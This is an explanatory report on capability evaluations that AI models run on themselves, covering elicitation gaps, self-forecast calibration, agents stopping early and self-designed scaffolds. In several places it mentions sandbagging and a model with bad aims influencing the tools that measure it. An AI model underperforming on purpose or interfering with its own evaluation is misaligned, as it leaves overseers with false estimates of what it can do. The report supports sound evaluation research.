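# What a failed test shows when an AI system evaluates its own capabilities

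## What is a self-run capability evaluation, and why is its score a lower bound?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do things like write working software, find security flaws or help somebody build a weapon. The results affect which models a company releases and with what safeguards. Models now do part of this testing themselves, by predicting what they can do, by attempting tasks and reporting the results, or by writing, running and grading the tests. A self-run evaluation is one in which the tested model, a copy of it or a closely related model does any of this work.

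Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent (a language model that can act on a computer by issuing commands) could recover a password hidden in a compiled program. The developer gives the agent a sample program and a sandbox (an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm), and tells it to find out whether it can do the job. The agent opens the file, tries a few commands without success, and after twenty minutes reports "not capable". The sandbox has no disassembler, the usual tool for turning a compiled program back into readable instructions, and no internet connection to download one. Most of the agent's allowance of time and text is still unused.

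The report may describe those twenty minutes accurately, but its conclusion also covers what the same model would do with a disassembler, a longer run, a better prompt or some training on similar programs. The failed attempt provides almost no evidence about any of these cases.

### Three forms of self-run evaluation

In a *self-report*, a model states whether it could do a task but does not attempt it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) collected these predictions and found that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

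The password case is a *self-administered test*. The agent attempts the task in its own environment, decides when to stop and reports the outcome, so the test's length and thoroughness depend on the agent being tested.

In a *self-run evaluation*, the model being tested, or a close relative, writes the tasks or the code, runs the tests, or grades the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic judged the risk of interference small in this case, but acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence the tools meant to measure it. An evaluation can also be self-run by design. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) has one model act as a "scientist" that studies a "subject"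 model. The method examines the subject's answers to tasks that test particular abilities, and the scientist then summarises what the subject can and cannot do. If the scientist and subject are the same model or belong to the same family, the whole evaluation is self-run.

The argument that a score is a lower bound applies only to tests in which the model attempted the task and a person or program counted the successes. A self-report is a forecast, which can be too high or too low. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found would make it too high.

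### Capability, performance and willingness

A test's *configuration* is everything it fixes besides the model and the task, including the prompt, the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts, the scaffold and the token budget. A *scaffold* (some authors say "harness") is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can issue a command, read the result and decide on the next step. A *token budget* is the amount of text the model may read and write before the test ends, counted in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. It measures how much computation the model may use.

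Changing the configuration to bring out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise one another. Further training on the task also counts as elicitation. AISI cites research that estimates the gain from such techniques to be about the same as from using five to twenty times as much computation in training.

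Philosophers have long distinguished what someone is able to do from what they do on a given occasion, and Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to AI. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes if he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but he still has the skill. On what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, a model is able to do something if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of background conditions. They think most machine-learning practitioners already work with this conception.

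The orthodox analysis leaves open who has to be able to bring those conditions about. A student with a free account can try a few prompts; a state intelligence service can hire specialists and retrain the model, if it has a copy. AISI accordingly relates a model's capabilities to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of particular kinds of actor. Adding a budget to the definition gives a formula:

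C(m, t, B) = max over e in E(B) of p(m, t, e)

Here m is the model, t is the task and e is a configuration. E(B) is the set of all configurations available to an actor with budget B, where the budget includes skill and access as well as money. *Performance*, p(m, t, e), is the model's success rate on the task in one configuration. *Capability*, C, is the highest success rate across all configurations in E(B). The *elicitation gap* is the difference between C and the success rate a test measured.

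The definition needs a budget because an actor without one could train a new and much better model from the old one, and every model would then count as capable of everything any model can do. The budget makes capability relative, but this is harmless because a richer actor can do whatever a poorer one can. E(B) therefore only grows as B grows, and C can rise with the budget but never fall. A level of ability that a student can reach is a minimum for the intelligence service too, but students' failure to get a model to do something doesn't show that a better-equipped actor would also fail.

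The line between the model and its configuration is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the procedure that selects each word as a background condition. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes two natural boundaries, one around the bare model and one around the deployed system with its prompt, scaffold and tools. An evaluator can use either boundary, as long as they use it consistently. The mistake in the password case was to test a deployed system with poor tools and draw a conclusion about the bare model. Retraining is harder to classify because it changes the parameters and so, on both accounts, strictly produces a different model. The formula still counts any retraining the actor can afford as part of e, because a decision about safety depends on what the actor ends up with.

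A model may also score low because it doesn't attempt the task. It may refuse or answer a different question, and a scoring program will record a failure either way. Let a be the share of runs in which the model attempts the task, and s its success rate in those runs. If runs without an attempt never succeed, the overall success rate is p = a × s. A model that refuses nine times in ten but succeeds in half of its attempts scores 5%, which looks like near-inability.

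Harding and Sharadin build this into their account, which says, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". In their sense, a model "tries" to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output, and this does not assume that the model has a will. Evaluators can check for trying by altering the input, since the answer should change when a number changes and stay the same when only the phrasing does. Harding and Sharadin propose discarding the outputs that fail such a check and computing the success rate on the rest. They warn that a model may "try" on only a narrow range of questions, in which case the remaining outputs support only a narrow claim.

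A developer can address refusals more directly by testing versions of the model that don't refuse. Anthropic also ran its evaluations on "helpful-only" versions of Claude Opus 4.6, without the safeguards and the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and its final assessment used the highest score that any version reached. This applies the formula by using the maximum over several versions in place of the maximum over everything an actor might try. A version without refusals could still be *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test, and the resulting failures may look exactly like failures caused by a lack of ability.

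### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

Suppose an evaluator runs a test in a single configuration, call it e₁, that the actor in question could also have used. Since C is the maximum over a set to which e₁ belongs,

p(m, t, e₁) ≤ C(m, t, B)

and that is all there is to the claim that a score is a lower bound. The measured rate can equal the capability, if e₁ happens to be the best configuration available. It cannot exceed it, leaving aside the chance error in any small number of runs.

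The model can do the task if at least one configuration in E(B) works, so one valid success proves that it can. Proving that it cannot would require showing that every configuration in E(B) fails, and a failure in e₁ rules out only e₁.

A single success shows only that the success rate in some configuration is above zero. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It will eventually produce any given answer, but nobody would call that an ability. For most purposes, capability means reliable success, which takes repeated runs to show. For some harmful acts, a single occurrence may be bad enough, and Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability vary with the capability.

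A hypothetical example shows how far a score can fall below a system's capability. An actor could use any of three configurations of the system, but an evaluator has tried only the simplest.

| Configuration (invented) | Success rate | Tried by the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| A: one prompt, no tools | 0% | Yes |
| B: the same prompt and a command line | 15% | No |
| C: command line, better scaffold, ten times the token budget | 40% | No |

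The evaluator reports 0%. The capability is 40% for an actor with the resources to run all three configurations, so the elicitation gap is 40 percentage points. For an actor with the resources to run only A and B, the capability is 15%. If the evaluator had also tried B, the reported lower bound would have risen to 15%, which is correct but well below 40%. Averaging the three rates wouldn't help, because the mean of about 18% matches no configuration in the table, and an actor who has found C has no reason to go back to A.

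When an evaluator writes that "a negative result is a lower bound", they mean that the capability is at least as high as the score. In this example the score is 0%, so the bound adds no information, because a success rate cannot be negative. The test does show how the model performed in configuration A, which may be useful if people will use the model that way. But it does not establish an *upper bound*, a level that the capability does not exceed. That would require some reason to believe that performance in B, C and every configuration nobody has thought of also stays below that level.

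This problem is worse in a self-administered test than in an ordinary one. An outside evaluator who gets 0% can go on to try configurations B and C. An agent in a sandbox generally can't increase its own token budget or replace its own scaffold, so it can't try those configurations however hard it works. It can vary only what it does within the configuration it was given, and a result of "not capable" then means, at best, not capable in that configuration.

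The idea came out of testing practice, and *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) credits it to AISI and to 2024 work by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate advanced models. The paper argues that, without the elicitation behind it, a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration. Published research often omits that configuration. *Frontier Lag* audited academic papers that evaluate language models, including some on models with a switchable reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on these models disclosed whether the mode was on.

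Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task "conclusively establishes" a system's capability, so demonstrated capabilities form a lower bound. Failures don't establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. More training, another scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might each turn the failure into a success. They add that models can learn from context, picking up a skill from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe and yet acquire what it lacks from a few worked examples.

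The main evidence concerns buffer overflows, programming errors that let data spill past the memory set aside for it. On a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of these flaws. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Since the model had not changed, the whole difference came from the configuration.

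One striking case proves that the gap can be almost as wide as the scale, but not that it usually is. Anthropic's document has examples of both small and large gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a prompt urging Claude Opus 4.6 to use its tools heavily and write its own tests raised its score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, an experimental scaffold achieved more than twice the performance of the standard one. Somebody who saw only the standard scores could not have told which of the two could be raised substantially. That is enough for Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion, which requires the gap to be unknown but not necessarily large.

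Barnett and Thiergart qualify their claim that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. If the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need only consider what people can elicit. A team that is better than any attacker at finding dangerous capabilities could in principle search the attacker's E(B) well enough to rule a capability out, particularly if it has advantages the attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations come near this standard, and they point out that the advantage disappears once an attacker steals the model's parameters. The approach fails even in principle for an AI system pursuing its own aims, because the system might use abilities that no human evaluator had found, and no human budget would then limit the set of configurations.

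In October 2026, Mahran called it a commonplace that tests put only a lower bound on capability, and he added a second reason for it, which concerns the evaluator. A system that can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and some finer ones, can always ignore the finer ones, and its answers will not reveal that it has them. A system that draws fewer distinctions than its evaluator must treat alike two inputs that the evaluator can tell apart, so a test that includes both will expose it. Passing therefore shows that the system perceives at least as much as the evaluator does, but it cannot show that the system perceives no more. On this account, more elicitation of the tested model cannot raise the lower bound, but an evaluator that draws finer distinctions can.

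This result is about discrimination, which Mahran calls necessary but not sufficient for competence. It also assumes that a model able to perceive the relevant distinctions can produce whatever answers a disguise would require, which may not be true of real models. The usual explanation, that nobody found the right configuration, is sufficient for the password case and requires neither a disguise nor this assumption.

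### What even the floor depends on

The score is a lower bound only on the system's ability at the tested task. If a system answers 60% of the questions in a standard set on computer security, Barnett and Thiergart accept that one can expect a similar rate on further questions from the same set. How much of that ability carries over to real work, which isn't drawn from the set, is a separate question. Even for the tested task, the inequality above is meaningful only if two conditions hold.

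A correct answer does not always show that a model has the capability being tested. Harding and Sharadin give a toy case in which a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is right but is no evidence that the model can add. Memorisation causes the same problem in practice, and they cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset used to test reasoning about cause and effect. Barnett and Thiergart's "conclusively" is therefore too strong as it stands. A completed task establishes a capability once the evaluator has ruled out luck, memorisation, shortcuts and grading errors. Grading errors are a greater concern when the tested model helped with the grading.

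The other condition is that the test must not give the system help that it won't have in use. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reasonably argues for letting people step in during a run, because agents meet obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as refusals, broken infrastructure and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots). The paper calls the best result an agent can reach with this help an "upper bound". In this report's terms, it is still a lower bound, since a better configuration might exist.

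Whether the score is a lower bound for a given actor depends on what human help the agent would have. A criminal can solve a CAPTCHA as easily as an evaluator can, so a run in which the evaluator solved one is fair evidence of what the criminal could get done. For an agent working unattended, the same run used a configuration outside E(B), and the inequality no longer applies. An agent that succeeds in 40% of runs with a person standing by might succeed in none without one, in which case 40% would not be a lower bound on what the agent can do alone.

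## Can a model say what it is able to do?

The developer in the password case could have skipped the sandbox and asked the agent whether it could recover the password. The agent would have answered in seconds, but its answer would have been a forecast. The only way to find out how far to trust a model's forecasts is to collect many of them, run the tasks and compare the forecasts with the results.

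### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model states a probability of success for each task in a set and then attempts them all. *Calibration* is how well its stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. A cruder measure, *overconfidence*, is the average forecast minus the share of tasks solved. *Discrimination* is how well the model rates the tasks it can do above those it can't. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The *Brier score*, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the average squared difference between forecast and result, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so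 lower is better.

Two invented models show how far these measures can come apart. Each attempts ten tasks and solves five.

| | Forecast on the 5 solved tasks | Forecast on the 5 failed tasks | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 30 points | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same forecast for every task, so the forecasts don't show which five it will solve. Model B's forecasts are far too high overall, but an evaluator who had seen a few of its results could use 80% as a cutoff and predict the rest without a mistake. The two models have the same Brier score. Model B's forecasts are more useful because a safety question is usually about a particular task.

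Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) produced something close to Model A in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained small models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of a set of maths problems itself, and 81.8% of the set was within its ability. These two rates are almost equal, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Choosing to solve every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time.

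### Forecasts on programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments, all on programming. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. The models were overconfident even though the instructions warned that a wrong prediction of success would lead to "a very costly mistake". Newer and larger models were not generally better forecasters. The Claude models' forecasts did improve with general ability, but most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the task first and then reported the result as a forecast.

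In their second experiment, a model's earnings depended on how well it forecast its own success. The model saw nine programming contracts one at a time and could accept or decline each. If it accepted, it gained $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Every model had previously solved half the tasks and failed the other half, which should have made the two kinds easier to tell apart than in an ordinary mix. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

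Over 512 such sequences, no model fully corrected its overconfidence. Average forecasts stayed above 50% throughout, although the models kept failing half the tasks. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, which is the right proportion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end than at the start, but mainly because they declined more contracts; they improved little at choosing which ones to decline. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, so the poor profits came from the forecasts. The stated probabilities predicted what the models went on to do, which is some reason to treat them as meaningful.

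The third experiment is the closest to an agent testing itself. Ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and re-estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on problems they went on to solve and slowly on problems they went on to fail, so discrimination rose early in the run, but it later fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step.

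Four of the set-ups in this experiment used OpenAI and Anthropic models in a reasoning mode. They forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse. This surprised Barkan and colleagues, who had expected training in step-by-step reasoning to encourage a model to notice when it was going wrong.

Models may become overconfident late in a task partly because they are judging their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured how confident models were in each of four mutually exclusive answers. These confidence levels should add up to 100%, but the totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when a user supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the conversation presented it as the model's own. The models were judging finished answers to multiple-choice questions, so the results only suggest what may happen in a long programming task.

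The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer near the frontier. A more recent study, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), tested how well three openly available models could forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, was off by 38 and 41 points. On one task where both models estimated an 88% chance of success, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

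### Reading confidence from choices

A stated percentage may reflect how people write about confidence more than anything about the model. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids stated percentages by borrowing a method from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can decline a trial. In the "Delegate Game", a model first sees how a teammate performed on a set of questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximize the number the team gets right. A model with usable information about its own ability should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

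Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions, and compared their choices about whether to answer with whether they had been right when they answered the same questions alone. The comparison used partial correlations, which remove the influence of surface clues such as a question's length and topic; 0 means no remaining relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many models showed a real relationship between being right and choosing to answer, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. For some models, Ackerman also compared the choices with the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, as a stand-in for an internal signal of confidence. This correlation was somewhat stronger, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model.

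Choices can also be biased. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect, which Ackerman (2026) suspects is a habit from training. An evaluator who took "I'll answer this one" as a claim of ability would therefore overrate those models. Ackerman also concedes that the game cannot fully rule out that models relied on surface clues, or on knowledge about their own abilities that they picked up in training. The signal is probably real and is stronger in newer models, but it is too weak to decide an individual case.

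### Training a model to forecast better

Before training, two small Qwen3 models studied by Yang and colleagues barely forecast their own success. Both chose to solve all 722 programming problems themselves, although one model solved only 56% of them in a single attempt and the other 68%. To improve these decisions, Yang and colleagues had each model attempt a set of maths or science problems five times and recorded which ones it could solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding decisions that matched this record.

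The training worked fairly well. On maths, it raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's macro F1 from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises giving the same answer to everything. On an unfamiliar maths benchmark graded by difficulty, the share of problems the model chose to solve fell from 90.7% in the easiest band to 5.8% in the hardest. The improvement carried over only partly to programming, which the training did not cover. The smaller of the two Qwen3 models still chose to solve at least 83% of the programming problems, although its success rate on a single attempt stayed below 60%.

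Training a model to describe its own abilities can also change those abilities. When Yang and colleagues used the simplest method, fine-tuning the models to output the correct label, the models kept on average only about a third of their original maths performance. Reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it. An evaluator who trains a model to give better self-reports therefore has to retest its abilities afterwards, as Yang and colleagues did.

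*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) casts some doubt on whether a model is a particularly good source on itself. Its benchmark has nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, including how likely it is to answer a problem correctly and whether a change to the prompt would alter its answer. The benchmark scores each model against a dummy predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies. If a model changes its answer in 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is 95% accurate but earns no credit. Like the comparison of Models A and B, this scoring is meant to reward knowledge of the particular case.

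Current models do only slightly better than the dummy predictor. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem. When a short misleading statement was added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted beforehand that the change would make no difference. A model that cannot predict the effect of one added sentence is unlikely to predict how a new scaffold would affect its performance.

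Reinforcement learning improved these predictions too, in three families of open models. Zeng and colleagues then had models predict each other's behaviour. If models predicted themselves through private access to their own workings, each should have been the best predictor of itself. They found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and a Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that their trained models' decisions followed their own success rates more closely than an unrelated model's. A model can learn facts specific to itself from its record of successes and failures, and another model that studied the same record could learn them as well.

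### When a model denies an ability it has

Nearly all the errors so far are overestimates, but a model that is overconfident on average can still underrate its ability on many individual tasks. The averages therefore don't justify treating a model's self-report as an upper limit on its ability, or believing the model whenever it says it can't do a task.

The most dramatic claim of underconfidence comes from an informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026. The experimenter asked chatbots to multiply increasingly long numbers without a calculator. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of solving the longest problems at below 1%, and under a plain prompt it gave up on them. When the prompt required it to attempt every problem and get the same answer by two methods, it solved all twelve, while still stating a confidence below 1%. The evidence is thin because each condition had four runs,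 one of which the experimenter discarded as an outlier, and two of the three chatbots may have used a hidden calculator. The low estimate was also roughly right for the plain prompt, perhaps because it led the model to stop early.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The study tested eleven models under a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident overall, as is usual. On easy tests of science trivia and reading, however, all the models except the smallest were underconfident.

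Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. Changing the number of years changes only the difficulty. The true probability comes from official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models gave a probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they gave 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence varied less with difficulty than their accuracy did, so it was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

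Michael and colleagues also found that the reasoning models' confidence followed the true probabilities much more closely than the other models' (a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48). This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that the life-expectancy questions are visibly easy or hard, since anyone can see that one year is a narrower target than twenty, whereas the hard part of a software problem may not be apparent until somebody has worked on it.

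These tests don't directly measure how often an agent wrongly predicts that it can't do a task, because the models stated their confidence along with an answer. They do show that models can either overestimate or underestimate themselves. If the pattern holds for agents, they should wrongly predict failure more often as better tools make a once difficult task easy. Sandbagging could also produce a low forecast.

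### What a self-report is good for

Even a perfectly accurate forecast would give only the model's performance in one configuration, not its capability. In Suvarna and colleagues' experiments, a small model called Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of the tasks on one benchmark in a single attempt, and 84.0% when one success in 32 attempts was enough. An accurate single-attempt forecast of 55% would be far too low for someone who can make 32 attempts and recognise a successful one. Forecasting errors add to this problem. Overconfidence can push a self-report above the model's capability, and underconfidence or a poor configuration can leave it below, so neither a "yes" as a lower bound nor a "no" as an upper bound is reliable.

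A model's self-report can still help an evaluator decide what to test first. Yang and colleagues had their trained 4-billion-parameter model choose which maths problems to answer itself and which to pass to a much larger model. Together the two models got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number of problems, chosen at random, went to the larger model. An evaluator without time to run every task could use forecasts in a similar way, starting with the tasks the model rates itself most likely to complete. A valid success on one of those tasks replaces the forecast with a measured lower bound on what the model can do. If the model fails after a confident forecast, the evaluator has reason to check the transcript for a missing tool or a broken test, although with models this overconfident the forecast itself will often be wrong.

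Low forecasts can also help identify where a little elicitation will improve a model's performance. Yang and colleagues selected training examples from a pool of medical exam questions, favouring those that a 4-billion-parameter model was likely to hand over to a stronger system. Fine-tuning on 5% of the pool raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 57%, compared with 48% after training on the whole pool. An evaluator who uses forecasts to choose tasks should therefore also test a random sample of those the model rated as hopeless, since otherwise the evaluator would never discover which of them it could in fact do.

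## Why does an agent that tests itself stop short of its limit?

An agent can report "not capable" in good faith after trying far less than it could have. Some agents stop with most of their budget unused, and others use all of it within a poor scaffold that a better designer would have replaced. In both cases the test underestimates what the agent can do.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3.7-Max had to complete a research project with several stages. The model wrote a hypothesis and a way to falsify it, then wrote that it was stopping and was "ready for your next instruction". It ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds, without running any experiments. The run scored zero, but that score is not evidence about whether the model could have done the research.

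### How often agents stop early

An agent stops too early only if the task was possible and the agent still had resources left. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark where both can be checked. The benchmark links small business jobs into long workflows, and a rule-based program first completes each workflow to prove that it can be done. An agent then gets as many tool calls as the program needed, plus a margin for mistakes.

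Five models attempted 1,050 of these workflows. Liu and colleagues examined the failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer, and counted those in which it had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its allotted tool calls. These made up 2.4% of the examined runs on the shortest workflows and 54.0% on the longest, which required the agent to read and write about sixteen times as much. Agents therefore quit early most often on long tasks, which are the hardest to judge from a brief attempt.

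Models also differ widely in how early they stop. *WorldLeague* (2026) tested eight models on physical tasks and recorded how much of the budget each had used when it wrongly declared a task done. The median was about 15% for a model called Jev and 19% for Gemini, but about 94% to 96% for Qwen, DeepSeek and Sol. These agents stopped because they thought they had finished, not because they had given up. In a self-administered test, that mistake would lead an agent to report wrongly that it was capable of the task.

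Early stopping is not always the main cause of failure. On the command-line tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents ran out of time in 79% of unsolved runs and stopped by themselves in only 19%. Agents also aren't generally too pessimistic about a task while they work on it. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a run whether they could still succeed within the budget. In runs that failed, they still answered yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This fits the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in programming agents. An evaluator has to check how much of its budget an agent left unused before concluding that it quit too soon.

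### What makes an agent stop

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments that Fulcrum Research published in June 2026. They used a task from an earlier Fulcrum post, *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, in which an agent has to learn the preferences of a judge, a language model that scores texts by a rubric the agent cannot see. In the June experiments, the agent wrote a prompt for a poem-writing model, the judge scored some of the poems, and the agent studied the scores and revised its prompt. Each scored poem used one "label" from a budget of between 100 and 10,000. The final result was the score of the agent's last prompt in a separate test.

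The researchers split an agent's performance into two parts. *Efficiency* is how much the score improves for each label bought, and *propensity* is how much of the budget the agent spends before it stops. The propensity of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent in most of the experiments, fell as its budget grew. It bought more labels, but a smaller share of those it could have bought.

The researchers raised efficiency by telling the models, in a short note added to the prompt, that the task was learnable, that some prompt would score close to perfect (around 9 on the judge's scale), and that a score of about 4 was far from the best possible. Opus 4.6 improved substantially without using more labels. It wrote more text for each label, which suggests it analysed the results more thoroughly. The effect was even larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the note alone raised its normalised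 score from 0.133 to 0.412.

The Fulcrum researchers describe the note as changing the agent's belief about whether the task is feasible. But the note also gave the agent information, because an agent that knows 9 is achievable can tell that its own 4 is poor. A long instruction to really try, which did not refer to the task, had no positive effect. Evaluators can make only limited use of such a note, because when they test whether a model can do a task at all, they usually don't know that success is possible and so can't honestly promise it.

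The researchers also tried four changes to the scaffold, to make the agent use more of its budget.

| Scaffold change | How it works | Result with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saves each submission and tells the agent to keep improving it | Most agents said nothing was left to improve and stopped buying labels |
| Submission gate | Withholds the final evaluation until the agent has spent 95% of its labels | Agents spent nearly all their labels, many of them on rescoring old prompts |
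| Handoff | Ends the agent when it submits, and starts a fresh one with its files and a summary | Among the highest scores |
| Compaction | Condenses the agent's record of its work every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

Handoff and the prompt changes together roughly doubled the score at every budget. Handoff and compaction both shorten the text an agent carries over from its earlier work, and this seems to matter in itself. At a budget of 1,000 labels, where agents already used nearly all their labels, the researchers split the budget among five successive agents, with 200 labels each. The score still rose, and the five agents together wrote about 2.4 times as much text as a single agent had.

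The work-harder loop produced the statements most like a negative self-report. In 13 of its 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent claimed it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options, with more than half of the budget left on average. One agent called its prompt optimal after using about 3,400 labels, when it was scoring a little below 6.

The agents in the study were trying to raise a score and were not asked what they were capable of. It is reasonable to infer that an agent's "I have tried everything" in a capability test deserves the same distrust, because these agents made such claims with ample budget left, and fresh agents on the same task went on to do better. But the evidence comes from one kind of task, in which every attempt gets a score and small improvements are nearly always possible. An agent trying to recover a password gets no such scores, and may be right that it has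 run out of ideas. The researchers present the results as proof that such effects exist, and hope to test the methods in more realistic settings.

Training can also teach an agent to stop early. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained a web-browsing agent on short exercises of one or two basic steps each. On complete tasks that it had not seen before, its median run shrank from 18 steps to 9. Training on the same exercises without the final "done" step removed the habit, and the typical run then used the whole budget of 40 actions. The success rate on the unfamiliar tasks did not improve. It was 34.4%, compared with 39.2% for the agent that stopped early, a difference well within chance. The agent could not combine the basic steps into a complete task, even with more time. An early stop therefore shows that a test was incomplete, but not whether the agent would have succeeded if it had continued.

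### Can a model design its own best scaffold?

An agent that uses its whole budget is still limited by its scaffold. If it can edit that software, it could try to build a better scaffold before testing itself, and the result would then depend on how well it designs scaffolds.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own designs with those of other models. Each "builder" model wrote a scaffold to help GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, answer questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the builders. Each builder could test its design on 5% of the questions, and a person then ran the finished scaffold on all 3,900.

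| Builder of the scaffold | Average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 0.488 |
| Grok-0.1 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.875 |
| Human researchers | 0.939 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 19 percentage points from scaffolds it designed itself and 39 from scaffolds designed by GPT-5.5. If it had tested itself and reported the best result it could get, it would have missed about half of the improvement possible with a stronger designer. Scaffolds from another model aren't always better, since Grok-0.1's did worse than GPT-5.4-mini's own.

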